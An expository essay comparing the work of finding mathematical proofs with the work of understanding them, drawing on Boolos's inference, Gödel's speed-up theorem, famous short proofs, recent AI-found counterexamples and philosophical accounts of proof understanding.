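2. If S(x) is inductive, so is S(x + 1). f(x + 1, 1) is again 2. If f(x + 1, y) is reachable, it belongs to every inductive set, including S(x). So f(x, f(x + 1, y)) is reachable, and by the third premise this is f(x + 1, y + 1).
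3. Starting from S(1) and using step 2 four times, we find that S(5) is inductive. It therefore contains 5, which means that f(5, 5) is reachable.
4. The numbers with property D form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has property D.

Boolos's proof uses second-order logic because its definition of "reachable" refers to *every* inductive set. First-order logic can make general statements only about individual objects, while second-order logic can also make them about sets of objects. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) adds that lemmas would not shorten the first-order proof enough, because first-order logic can't express the lemma it needs. f(5, 5) is a tower of twos with an unimaginable number of levels, and by Orevkov's upper bound, removing lemmas adds only about one level for each line of the proof. A first-order proof with lemmas would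 therefore also have too many lines to write down.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Gödel had announced a general result about such savings in 1936. First-order arithmetic allows general statements about whole numbers, second-order arithmetic also allows them about sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic about sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel's theorem states that for any computable function h, however fast it grows, there are theorems at every level that have a proof of some k steps one level up, but no proof of h(k) steps or fewer at their own level. He never published a proof. Buss credits Andrzej Mostowski, and later Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski, with proving the version that measures length in symbols. Buss proved a stronger version for steps in 1994.

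An example in *Long and short proofs* (Calude and Staiger, 2022) shows where such savings come from. Using Gödel's methods, one can write a sentence of first-order arithmetic that means:

"This statement has no proof in first-order arithmetic with fewer than N symbols."

Consider the sentence "This sentence has no proof in first-order arithmetic with fewer than N symbols", where N is larger than 10^80, a rough estimate of the number of particles of ordinary matter in the universe. If the sentence had such a proof, it would be false, and first-order arithmetic would prove a false sentence. Assuming that this can't happen, the sentence is true. First-order arithmetic can also prove it, by checking that no string with fewer than N symbols is a proof of it, but any proof must have at least N symbols.

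The short argument depends on first-order arithmetic being reliable, which second-order arithmetic can prove but first-order arithmetic can't. The pigeonhole abbreviations, by contrast, only rename things the system could already express. Someone who doubts the stronger axioms has no reason to accept the short proof.

### Theorems with no computable limit on proof length

Calude and Staiger give a short argument that no program can calculate, from the length of a theorem, how long its shortest proof might be. The argument applies to any consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list.

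Suppose some computable function b(n) gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of any theorem of n symbols. For any statement, a program could then calculate b(n), generate every string up to that length and check whether any of them proves the statement. If none did, the statement would have no proof. The program could therefore tell theorems from non-theorems, but Gödel's and Turing's work shows that no program can do this for such theories, so no such computable function exists.

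It follows that infinitely many theorems have shortest proofs longer than 2^n, and the same is true for a tower of n twos and even for Boolos's f(n, n). A program can still check any of these proofs in time polynomial in the proof's length, but for some theorems the shortest proof is too long for any physical computer to store.

This also affects the plan in Gödel's letter to von Neumann, because no computable rule can choose a large enough limit on proof length for every formula. The result doesn't apply to simpler theories, such as the theory of whole numbers with only addition, where a program can determine which statements are theorems. It also doesn't imply that interesting theorems have long proofs. Calude and Staiger stress that a theorem with a long proof isn't necessarily important.

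### Inventing a concept and learning one

Part of the work of finding a proof can be inventing the concept that makes it short. Boolos's inference gives a rough test of how large that part is. The 2022 paper by Benzmüller and colleagues reports that no automated prover could prove it unaided, not even those able to express the short proof. The researchers supplied definitions equivalent to "inductive" and to "f(x, y) is reachable". A prover called E then found a proof in 13.8 seconds, and in 0.3 seconds when they merged the two definitions into one. E discovered the necessary lemmas on its own.

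For this prover, nearly all the difficulty was in finding a one-line definition. In 2026, Benzmüller and colleagues wrote that provers still generally need someone to supply that definition. These provers are designed to search for proofs without lemmas, so the test is weak evidence about language models, which may know the definition from Boolos's paper.

A reader who is given the concept doesn't have to repeat the search. The colouring of the chessboard takes a minute to explain, and the explanation is no longer for a thousand-by-thousand board than for an eight-by-eight one. Resolution proofs of the same fact grow exponentially as the board gets larger, so the gap between searching without the concept and understanding with it keeps growing too. But the concept also helps the finder. Anyone who has thought of the colours can immediately prove the result for every larger board, so finding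 each of those proofs is as easy as following it.

Finding proofs can keep getting harder relative to understanding them only if new theorems keep requiring new ideas. Gödel's speed-up theorem suggests that they will, since at every order of logic some theorems have drastically shorter proofs in the next order. It doesn't settle whether learning the ideas takes less work than inventing them.

A short definition can also take a long time to learn. "Belongs to every inductive set" is five words, but a reader who has never reasoned about all sets at once may need hours of examples before step 2 of Boolos's proof makes sense. For the pigeonhole principle, a reader who dislikes Cook's abbreviations can read Buss's counting proof instead. Boolos's inference has no such alternative in first-order logic, because every first-order proof of it is too long to write down.

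## Theorems whose short proofs took decades to find

In Boolos's inference, nearly all the difficulty lay in one short definition. Mathematicians have had similar experiences with theorems they cared about much more. In several famous cases, they searched for a proof for many years, and a specialist could read the one they found in less than a morning.

### The sensitivity conjecture

Karthikeyan, Sinha and Patil (2019), in *On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture*, describe the problem in terms of a light bulb wired to n switches. The *sensitivity* of the wiring is the largest number of switches, at any single setting, that would each change the bulb if flipped alone. *Block sensitivity* is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of switches, at any single setting, that would each change the bulb if the whole group were flipped. It is never smaller than sensitivity, and it is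 closely tied to other measures, such as how many switches a program must check to tell whether the bulb is on.

In 1989 Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy asked whether block sensitivity is always at most some fixed power of sensitivity. Thirty years later the best upper bound was still exponential in sensitivity, although the largest known gap was only quadratic.

Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial had shown in 1992 that a statement about cubes would settle the question. Each setting is a corner of an n-dimensional cube, labelled by n bits, and an edge joins two corners if they differ in one bit. Half of the 2^n corners have an even number of 1s, and no two of these are neighbours. The statement concerns sets with one more corner than that, 2^(n−1) + 1 in all. Fan Chung, Zoltán Füredi, Ronald Graham and Paul Seymour had proved in 1988 that some corner in any such set must have at least roughly (log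 n)/2 neighbours in the set, with logarithms to base 2. They also gave an example of such a set where no corner has more than √n neighbours, rounded up. In 1,048,576 dimensions, their theorem guaranteed a corner with at least nine neighbours, while the limit in their example was 1,024.

Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that the answer is √n. The proof, with one later simplification, goes as follows.

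1. Mark each edge of the cube +1 or −1. Start with a single edge marked +1. To add a dimension, take two copies of the cube, reverse every sign in the second copy, and join matching corners with edges marked +1. Two corners that differ in two bits are then always linked by two routes whose signs, multiplied along each route, are opposite.
2. Let A be the matrix with a row and a column for each corner, whose entries are the signs of the edges, or 0 where there is no edge. Each entry of A^2 adds up the signs of all two-step routes between two corners. A corner has n routes back to itself, out and back along each edge, and each counts +1. Routes between different corners come in pairs that cancel. So A^2 = nI, where I is the identity matrix.
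3. Put a number x(v) on each corner v. Applying A replaces it with the signed sum of the neighbours' numbers. Since A^2 = nI, the only factors by which A can multiply a whole assignment of numbers are √n and −√n. The diagonal of A is all zeros, so each factor accounts for half of the 2^n dimensions. The assignments that A multiplies by √n therefore leave us 2^(n−1) free choices.
4. Now take any set of 2^(n−1) + 1 corners and require x to be 0 outside it. That is 2^(n−1) − 1 equations in 2^(n−1) unknowns, so some solution is not zero everywhere.
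5. Let v be the corner where x is largest in absolute value, and suppose v has d neighbours in the set. The signed sum of their numbers equals √n × x(v), but it can't exceed d × |x(v)| in size. So d is at least √n.

A square shows what the minus sign does. Its edges carry +1, except the one between 10 and 11, which carries −1. We leave out corner 11 by giving it the value 0, and we put √2 on corner 00 and 1 on both 01 and 10. At each corner, the neighbours' values, multiplied by the signs on the connecting edges, add up to √2 times the corner's own value. The sum is √2 × √2 = 2 at 00, √2 at both 01 and 10, and 1 − 1 = 0 at 11.

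The link to switches is also short. Write on and off as +1 and −1, and express the bulb's state f as a polynomial in the switches. Suppose first that f has degree n, so it has a term containing all n switches. Let g be f times the product of all the switches. The average of g is the coefficient of that product in f, which isn't zero, so g takes one of its two values on more than half the corners. By Huang's theorem, one of these corners has at least √n neighbours with the same value of g. Flipping one switch reverses the sign of the product, so f must differ at each of these neighbours, and the sensitivity is at least √n. If f has a lower degree d, the same argument applied to the switches in one of its longest terms shows that the sensitivity is at least √d. Earlier work had shown that block sensitivity is at most d^2, so block sensitivity is at most the fourth power of sensitivity.

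Step 4 simplifies Huang's original argument, which used Cauchy's interlace theorem. That theorem limits how much the eigenvalues of a matrix (the factors by which it can stretch a vector) change when we delete rows and columns. Shalev Ben-David replaced it with a dimension count in a comment on *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, a blog post by his former adviser, Aaronson. Aaronson had just written that he found it hard to imagine that even God knew a simpler proof, and he then admitted he was wrong.

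Huang described his search in the same comments. Michael Saks introduced him to the problem in November 2012, and within weeks he had tried every combinatorial technique he knew without improving even the constant in the 1988 bound. By mid-2013 he suspected that he should study the largest eigenvalue, and he came back to the problem whenever he learned a new tool. By late 2018 he could get a multiple of √n from the ordinary matrix of the cube, without minus signs, but only for sets that exceed half the corners by a fixed proportion. In June 2019, while writing a grant proposal in a Madrid hotel, he realised that the argument about the largest number still works if some edges carry minus signs. He found suitable signs after a little trial and error.

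The proof fills about a page and a half, and Aaronson read and understood it in half an hour. He estimated that finding it took hundreds of thousands or millions of times as much effort as completely grasping it, counting the years or decades he guessed everyone had spent searching. Twenty-five years of full-time work is about 100,000 half-hours, so the lower end of his range fits that guess better. He understood the proof so quickly partly because he already knew the tools and had spent weeks on the conjecture himself.

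One of Aaronson's readers asked why the minus signs work, and he knew of no answer shorter than the proof. *The sensitivity conjecture, induced subgraphs of cubes, and Clifford algebras* (Mathews, 2019) soon made the signs look less arbitrary. In a Clifford algebra, swapping two different generators reverses the sign of their product. If each generator flips one switch, flipping switches 1 and 2 leads to the same corner in either order, but the two orders give opposite signs, so they cancel as in step 2.

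### Kakeya sets over finite fields

Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite-field Kakeya conjecture needs even less. Suppose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime q, so n-dimensional space has q^n points and every line has q. A *Kakeya set* contains a line in every direction. In 1999 Thomas Wolff asked whether such a set must fill at least a fixed fraction of the space, which may depend on n but not on q. He hoped the question would help him understand a harder problem about sets in ordinary space that contain a unit segment in every direction.

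Researchers first compared the sizes of sets of sums, a method from additive number theory. For general n this guaranteed about q^(4n/7) points, which in 21 dimensions is q^12 out of q^21. Dvir (2008), in *On the size of Kakeya sets in finite fields*, used polynomials instead. His first version gave q^(n−1), up to a constant, and Noga Alon and Terence Tao then noticed how to get the full q^n:

1. A polynomial of degree at most q − 1 in n variables has at least q^n/n! coefficients. If a Kakeya set has fewer points than that, some nonzero polynomial P is 0 at all of them, because each point imposes only one linear equation on the coefficients.
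2. The set contains a line in any given direction y. Along this line P is a polynomial in one variable with degree at most q − 1 and q zeros, so all its coefficients are 0.
3. The leading coefficient is the value at y of the highest-degree part of P. That part is therefore 0 for every y, which is impossible for a nonzero polynomial of degree below q.

A reader who knows that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots can follow Dvir's proof in perhaps 15 minutes. Dvir was a doctoral student in computer science, where since about 1980 people had used the fact that nonzero polynomials have few zeros to test whether two formulas are equal. The search for a proof had lasted nine years, although the tool it needed existed before the question was posed.

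Dvir's count of zeros doesn't apply to Wolff's original problem, which is set in ordinary space, where a line has infinitely many points. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists the four-dimensional case among the results claimed in the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. About half of those manuscripts were still unverified at release.

### Three proofs of the prime number theorem

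The prime number theorem states that the number of primes up to x is close to x/log x (using the natural logarithm), and that the ratio of the two approaches 1 as x grows. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the formula gives about 72,382. Adrien-Marie Legendre proposed an approximation of this kind in 1798, according to Goldfeld's *The Elementary Proof of the Prime Number Theorem*.

Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem in 1896. Both used the Riemann zeta function, 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, where s is a complex number. They showed that the function is never 0 when the real part of s is 1, and deduced the theorem from this. Zagier (1997), in *Newman's Short Proof of the Prime Number Theorem*, calls their proofs long and intricate. De la Vallée Poussin's first proof of the fact about zeros took about 25 pages, but mathematicians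 soon reduced it to a few lines.

Many hoped for an *elementary* proof of the prime number theorem, meaning one that avoids complex analysis. Hardy (1922) used the theorem to illustrate the idea that some theorems "lie deep". He thought an elementary proof extraordinarily unlikely, and believed that finding one would force mathematicians to rewrite the whole theory. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found one in 1948 and published it in 1949, but the theory didn't have to be rewritten. Zagier describes the elementary proof as very intricate and much less clearly motivated than the one that uses complex analysis.

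Donald Newman published a much shorter proof of the prime number theorem in 1980. Let ϑ(x) be the sum of log p over all primes p up to x. The theorem is equivalent to saying that ϑ(x)/x approaches 1, and Newman gets this from the fact that the integral of (ϑ(x) − x)/x^2 from 1 to infinity converges. Suppose ϑ(x) were at least 1.1x for arbitrarily large x. Since ϑ never decreases, ϑ(t) would be at least t for every t from x to 1.1x, and each such stretch would add at least 0.004 to the integral. There would be infinitely many of these stretches, so the integral couldn't converge. The same reasoning rules out 0.9x, or any other multiple except 1.

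Newman uses complex analysis only to prove that the integral converges. He integrates around a large circle of radius R and inserts a factor, 1 + z^2/R^2, which keeps the error below a constant divided by R, so the error goes to zero as R grows.

Zagier's account of the whole proof takes less than three pages and uses hardly anything beyond Cauchy's theorem, the central result of a first course in complex analysis. A reader who has taken that course might need an hour or two to follow it. One who hasn't would need months to prepare. They could start sooner on the elementary proof, which is called elementary because of the tools it uses rather than its ease or elegance, but its argument is harder to follow.

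The search for the short proof also continued long after the theorem was known to be true. Cauchy's theorem was already old in 1896, but nobody used it this way for another 84 years.

### Unit distances in the plane

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, most points have four others at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. Erdős got more pairs by picking a longer distance in the grid and shrinking the grid until that distance was 1. For example, 65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2, so a step of 1 across and 8 up and a step of 4 across and 7 up both have length √65. Counting reflections, there are 16 such steps. If we shrink a large grid by a factor of √65, most of its points have 16 others at distance 1, which makes about 8n pairs.

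The more prime factors of the form 4k + 1 a number has, the more steps it gives. Multiplying 65 by 17 doubles the steps to 32, but the steps are also longer, so the grid needs about 17 times as many points to hold them. Each later prime, such as 29 or 37, doubles the steps again but enlarges the grid by a greater factor, so the number of steps grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best upper bound, proved in 1984, is of order n^(4/3).

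An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter version of the model's proof and reflections on it.

The model kept the primes small and changed the number system. Erdős's grid points are Gaussian integers, where 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, a number of length 1. The Gaussian integers belong to a *number field* of degree 2, where two fractions specify each number. In suitable fields of degree 2f, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of mirror-image factors. We can choose one factor from each pair independently, and enough of the combinations yield numbers of length 1. Each extra pair therefore multiplies the number of unit steps by a constant. Because the primes stay small, it also multiplies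 the number of points by a constant. The number of steps from a typical point then grows like a fixed power of n, which Erdős had thought impossible.

A number in such a field corresponds to f different points in the plane, and all f must stay within a fixed distance of the origin to keep the set finite. The proof uses fields in which a number of length 1 in one of these positions has length 1 in all of them, so a unit step moves each of the f points by a distance of only 1. Such fields must also exist for arbitrarily large f while their root discriminant, a measure of their complexity, stays below a fixed limit. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had proved the key theorem in the 1960s.

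Alon and colleagues work out an explicit example with an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, so the improvement over n doesn't reach a factor of 2 until n has about 5 × 10^36 digits.

Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, gives four reasons why people missed the construction. A good mathematician would have had to:

- spend significant time on the conjecture in the first place
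- seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős had often said he believed it
- think that other number fields were promising enough to spend a lot of time on
- know enough class field theory to recognise that existing theorems supply the fields

The third condition was harder to meet than it sounds. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one field and enlarge the region. Will Sawin shows that this gives Erdős's bound again for any field, so the result gives no reason to try a sequence of larger fields. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He considered increasing the degree but found the idea "very scary" because such constructions are hard to control and often fail. Most of the model's written reasoning, by contrast, consisted of attempts to build a counterexample.

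The model's proof was correct but more delicate than necessary. It used many different primes and only two choices for each pair of factors. Requiring more primes to split puts more conditions on the field, which force its root discriminant to grow. The model showed that the gain from using more primes outweighs this growth. After reading the proof, Sawin suggested using one prime and taking high powers of its factors. The number of choices for each pair can then be as large as we like without changing the field, so the proof no longer needs that comparison.

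The complete argument now takes a few pages. Victor Wang estimates that understanding it requires one or two semesters of graduate algebraic number theory, and thinks people would have been less willing to check the details if the argument had been a bit longer. Daniel Litt, who already knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction, soon convinced himself that the proof was right. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who works in a different area, writes that he lacks the background to assess it in detail.

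### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The next famous conjecture to be settled needed far less background to check. Consider a map that sends each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z, with complex numbers allowed throughout. Its *Jacobian determinant*, calculated from the derivatives, measures how the map stretches small volumes. Wherever it isn't 0, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, the map has a polynomial inverse if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. In particular, the map would never send two points to the same place, however far apart they were.

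On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a short post on X, which Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes in its title. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Writing w for 1 + xy, the three new coordinates are:

- w^3 z + y^2 w (4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x w^2 z + 3x y^2 (4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x^2 y − x^3 z

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture maps the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), which a reader can check by hand in ten minutes. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Checking the determinant takes longer by hand, but computer algebra does it almost at once. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the counterexample in the proof assistant Isabelle on the day it was announced (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the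 Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

None of this explains why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), Tao points out that the Jacobian determinant of three polynomials of degree 7 in three variables could have degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 of its coefficients must vanish, but each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map.

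Other mathematicians soon worked out a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it with as little algebraic geometry as he could. It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three different roots, and any one of them could have come from L, so three different pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic. That is why three points can land on the same place. But if L and Q have no root in common, a small change to them moves the roots only slightly, and we can still tell which root belongs to L. Nearby pairs therefore give different cubics. (Tao also fixes the scale of L and Q, since doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.)

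Each pair has five coefficients. Fixing the scale and one coefficient of the cubic leaves a three-dimensional set, which has to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves that it is by finding polynomial coordinates for it, but he calls this a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. His explanation runs to several pages, so a reader can confirm the result much faster than they can learn where it came from.

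The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, which according to Liu is the case that experts mostly care about.

### Are these cases typical?

Mathematicians retell these stories because the proofs are short, so a list of them will show a large gap between finding a proof and reading it, whether or not theorems in general have one. Aaronson considers a more ordinary case, a typical paper at a leading conference in theoretical computer science, which probably takes its authors several months to write and would take a newcomer several months to understand fully. He puts the ratio between the two times at 4 or 5.

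Litt thinks short proofs of well-known conjectures have been rare historically. In an interview with Epoch AI before the 2026 disproofs, he argued that if mathematics were full of easy problems that everyone had overlooked, people would stumble on their solutions more often. Resolving an important conjecture usually takes several new ideas or long developments elsewhere in the field. He added that AI systems had not yet begun to settle interesting open questions, which he took as mild evidence for the same view.

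That last piece of evidence has since reversed. After the unit distance result, Litt expected quite a few more such cases, and Liu reports that in October OpenAI released 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems. The proofs aren't necessarily short. Alpöge's August 2026 manuscript, which he produced with Claude, takes 108 pages to construct a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere.

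The number of years a problem stays open is a poor measure of the work put into it. Eighty years passed between Erdős's question and its answer, but most of the effort probably went into trying to prove a false statement. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if, a month earlier, someone had assembled the experts who wrote about the disproof and asked them to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution. If she is right, finding the counterexample would have taken these experts about as much work as understanding it, and the main difficulty was knowing to look for one. Her claim is hard to test because those experts have now seen the answer. Gowers suspects that an expert would have needed very little hinting.

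The two disproofs have another advantage, because a single exception refutes a general claim and can be as easy to check as Cole's factors of 2^67 − 1. Gowers first misheard the news and believed that the model had *proved* Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, which he could imagine a computer reaching by trying many things and getting lucky. Huang's and Dvir's theorems can't be proved by a single example, since each makes a claim about every set of a certain kind.

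First proofs can make a theorem seem harder to understand than it needs to be. For the prime number theorem, the gap between the difficulty of finding a proof and that of understanding one looks much smaller with the proofs of 1896 than with Newman's later proof. A long and clumsy proof may only mean that the right concepts have yet to appear, so a theorem that looks hard to understand today may become easy. But it is unfair to compare the work of finding the first proof with the time it takes to read the latest one, because simplifying the proof also took work, and readers in 1896 didn't have the simpler version.

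These cases show that a gap of this size can occur for theorems that many able people wanted to prove. Finding out how common such gaps are, and whether they widen as theorems get harder, would take different evidence. Researchers could choose a list of problems before anyone knows which have short proofs, record how much work each solution takes, and time how long readers need to understand it. If the ratio of solving work to reading time rose with the difficulty of the problem, that would suggest a growing gap. OpenAI's 4,000 problems come closest to such a list, but researchers could time readers only on the proofs that the model found, and the problems it failed to solve probably include many theorems with long proofs.

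## What understanding a proof requires beyond checking it

To measure how long people take to understand a proof, we need a way to tell when they have understood it. Mathematicians and philosophers have suggested several signs of understanding, and a reader can show one without the others.

### The reasons for a route

Poincaré (1905), in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, compared a reader who only checks a proof's steps to someone who watches a chess game knowing only how the pieces move. The spectator can confirm that every move is legal but doesn't know why the player chose it over another. Poincaré thought that even a reader who can repeat every step of a proof in order may not understand it. Logic allows many valid sequences of steps, and in his view a mathematician needs intuition to pick the one that leads to the goal. A reader also needs intuition to see why the mathematician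 picked it.

Poincaré didn't think intuition could replace checking. Earlier mathematicians had found it obvious that every continuous curve has a tangent, which is false. A reader can have a strong sense of where an argument is going and still accept a wrong conclusion.

More than a century later, Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, described being in much the same position as the chess spectator. The theorem concerns games in which two players answer a referee's questions. They share entangled quantum particles but can't talk to each other. If they can't be certain of winning one copy of the game, the theorem limits how slowly their chance of winning n copies at once can shrink as n grows. In 2016 Yuen proved that this chance falls at least as fast as some power of 1/n. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model proved that it falls exponentially.

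Yuen presumed that the proof was correct, since it reportedly came with a Lean version, and guessed that he might need an afternoon to check the calculations. He still wouldn't know why anyone would have tried this approach, whether it belongs to some broader theory, or what else it could prove. OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning goes straight from the problem statement to the key construction. The written proof has long routine preliminaries, and its decisive step appears in Section 4 without comment. Yuen asked ChatGPT his questions for about an hour and found the answers frustrating. He wrote that the Lean proof gave him no understanding.

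These were first impressions, and Yuen suspects that specialists in operator theory already know the techniques. Part of what he lacked may have been background knowledge. But he had spent years on the problem, and the proof starts where his own paper left off, so few readers were better prepared for it.

### Ideas and details

The topologist William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget that it was a reply.

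Thurston's main example was the derivative. We can think of it as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, as the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point, or as a set of rules for manipulating formulas. He listed seven such ways of thinking and remembered learning each as something new and having to reconcile it with the others. They start to look alike when we write them out as precise definitions.

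He also described how much longer a proof can take to convey in writing than in conversation. One specialist can often explain a significant new result to another in minutes, with gestures and sketches. A talk to a room of specialists takes an hour, and the 15- or 20-page paper takes them hours or days to read. Someone who knows the field reads for the thoughts "between the lines" and skips much of the formal setup.

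According to Thurston, people are usually not very good at checking the formal correctness of proofs but quite good at noticing potential weaknesses in them. He thought mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas. For example, experts came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn complained in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that Thurston had steered the discussion away from the written record and from honesty about what an author has actually proved.

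Wiles's proof gives each side some support. The experts were right that the approach could work, but the version he announced in 1993 had a serious gap. A referee's line-by-line check exposed it, and Wiles and Richard Taylor needed until September 1994 to get around it.

### What a reader who understands can do

Avigad proposes to describe mathematical understanding through abilities, and doesn't expect to find one simple definition of it. If we ask a teacher what it means that a student understands complex analysis, the teacher will probably tell us which problems the student can solve and which theorems they can apply. Understanding a proof includes being able to justify each step, but also being able to discover the proof and others like it. Avigad sets aside how a brain or a computer produces these abilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly defines understanding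 how a neural network makes decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals.

Abilities can be tested. Take the fact that the product of two sums of two squares is again a sum of two squares. One reader has multiplied out the identity that proves it, and another has learned the proof that uses Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi. We could ask both of them to do the following:

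- Reconstruct the identity a week later. The first reader has to remember where the minus sign goes. The second multiplies a + bi by c + di and reads off the answer.
- Adapt the proof to numbers of the form a^2 + 2b^2. The second reader replaces i with a square root of −2 and finds that (a^2 + 2b^2)(c^2 + 2d^2) = (ac − 2bd)^2 + 2(ad + bc)^2. For example, 3 × 11 = 33 = 1^2 + 2 × 4^2. The first reader can put some 2s into the old identity but has to guess where.
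- Predict whether the proof works for sums of three squares. The second reader knows that it would need a way to multiply triples of numbers that also multiplies their norms, and can look for one. None exists, because 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 and 5 = 4 + 1 + 0 are sums of three squares but 15 isn't.

A person can pass one test of understanding a proof and fail another. Shalev Ben-David, for example, simplified Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture while the minus signs in it still looked arbitrary.

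The philosophers Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, whom Avigad cites, give a more manageable version of the test that a reader be able to discover the proof. In their view, a reader has to see the proof as the result of a rational plan and be able to reconstruct how someone could have arrived at it, even if no one actually arrived at it that way. Understanding a proof by this standard can take less work than finding it. Huang worked on the sensitivity conjecture on and off for more than six years, and a reader can skip everything he tried that failed.

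### Do some proofs explain?

In 1978 the philosopher Mark Steiner argued that some proofs explain their theorems and others only establish them. His criterion resembles the adaptation test. An explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, and changing that property while keeping the idea of the proof yields a matching new theorem. The proof using Gaussian integers meets this criterion, since changing i^2 from −1 to −2 turns a theorem about a^2 + b^2 into one about a^2 + 2b^2.

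Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that something is an explanation only as an answer to somebody's question. Multiplying out is a complete answer to whether the two-squares rule holds for all whole numbers, but not to why the rule works for two squares and fails for three. Avigad adds that mathematicians also praise proofs for simplicity, generality and depth, so a theory of explanation would cover only part of what they value.

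The dispute affects what a puzzled reader should do next. If Steiner is right, the proof Yuen was looking at may not explain its theorem, and further study won't help much until someone finds a better one. If explanation depends on the question, the proof may already contain the answers, and a specialist in operator theory could find them. The two-squares identity suggests that both can happen, because a reader who studies it long enough may notice the rule for multiplying complex numbers.

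### Counting hints

In his remarks in the paper by Alon and colleagues on the unit distance conjecture, Gowers describes a way to measure the difficulty of a proof. He calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", and it came out of discussions in his research group at Cambridge. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Gowers replaces the program with a sequence of hints and the computer with an expert, and asks how many bits of hints the expert would need to reconstruct the proof.

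The number of bits isn't enough on its own, because an expert without a k-bit hint can always try all 2^k possibilities. Gowers therefore suggests measuring difficulty by something like

2^k + t

where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof from the hint. Each extra bit doubles the first term, so a 10-bit hint is one of about a thousand possibilities and a 30-bit hint is one of about a billion.

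For the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which replaced Erdős's square grid with points from ever larger number systems, he gives three hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes small.

Gowers measures the length of the hints by imagining a book that assigns short codes to those that are often useful. "Look for a proof" and "look for a counterexample" might be coded as 0 and 1, so the first hint would be a single bit. The second hint also has a short code because it is a standard move. It would lead a mathematician to treat the grid points as Gaussian integers and then try other number systems. The third hint, which came from Sawin, is more specific, but it can be shortened because the mathematician would already be considering number fields. Sawin thought that this hint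 would have helped an expert make substantial progress, though the rest of the proof would probably still have been more than an exercise.

The whole sequence seems fairly short to Gowers, since many of the remaining ideas were in the literature and an expert would need at most a reminder to look them up. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem, the number of *different* distances among n points, would need a much longer sequence. He says he is "speculating wildly" and gives no figure for either proof.

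Gowers also raises several objections to his measure, including that a short hint can be very surprising. He had thought a little about the unit distance problem, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture, so the first hint would have been worth more to him than one bit. If an expert gives the conjecture a 1 in 32 chance of being false, we could count the hint as 5 bits, because 2^5 = 32. With this correction, 2^k is roughly the number of ideas that an expert would try before reaching the right one, starting with the most plausible.

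Another objection is that the formula ignores the time it takes to explore the possible sequences of hints. Someone may work on a wrong hint for months before giving it up. In the worst case the search takes 2^k × t, the same form as Levin's universal search. The search is much faster if each correct hint brings some sign of progress. Three 5-bit hints then take at most 3 × 32 = 96 attempts, compared with 32,768 if they can only be tested together. The second hint for the unit distance problem brought no such sign, because no fixed number field improves on Erdős's bound.

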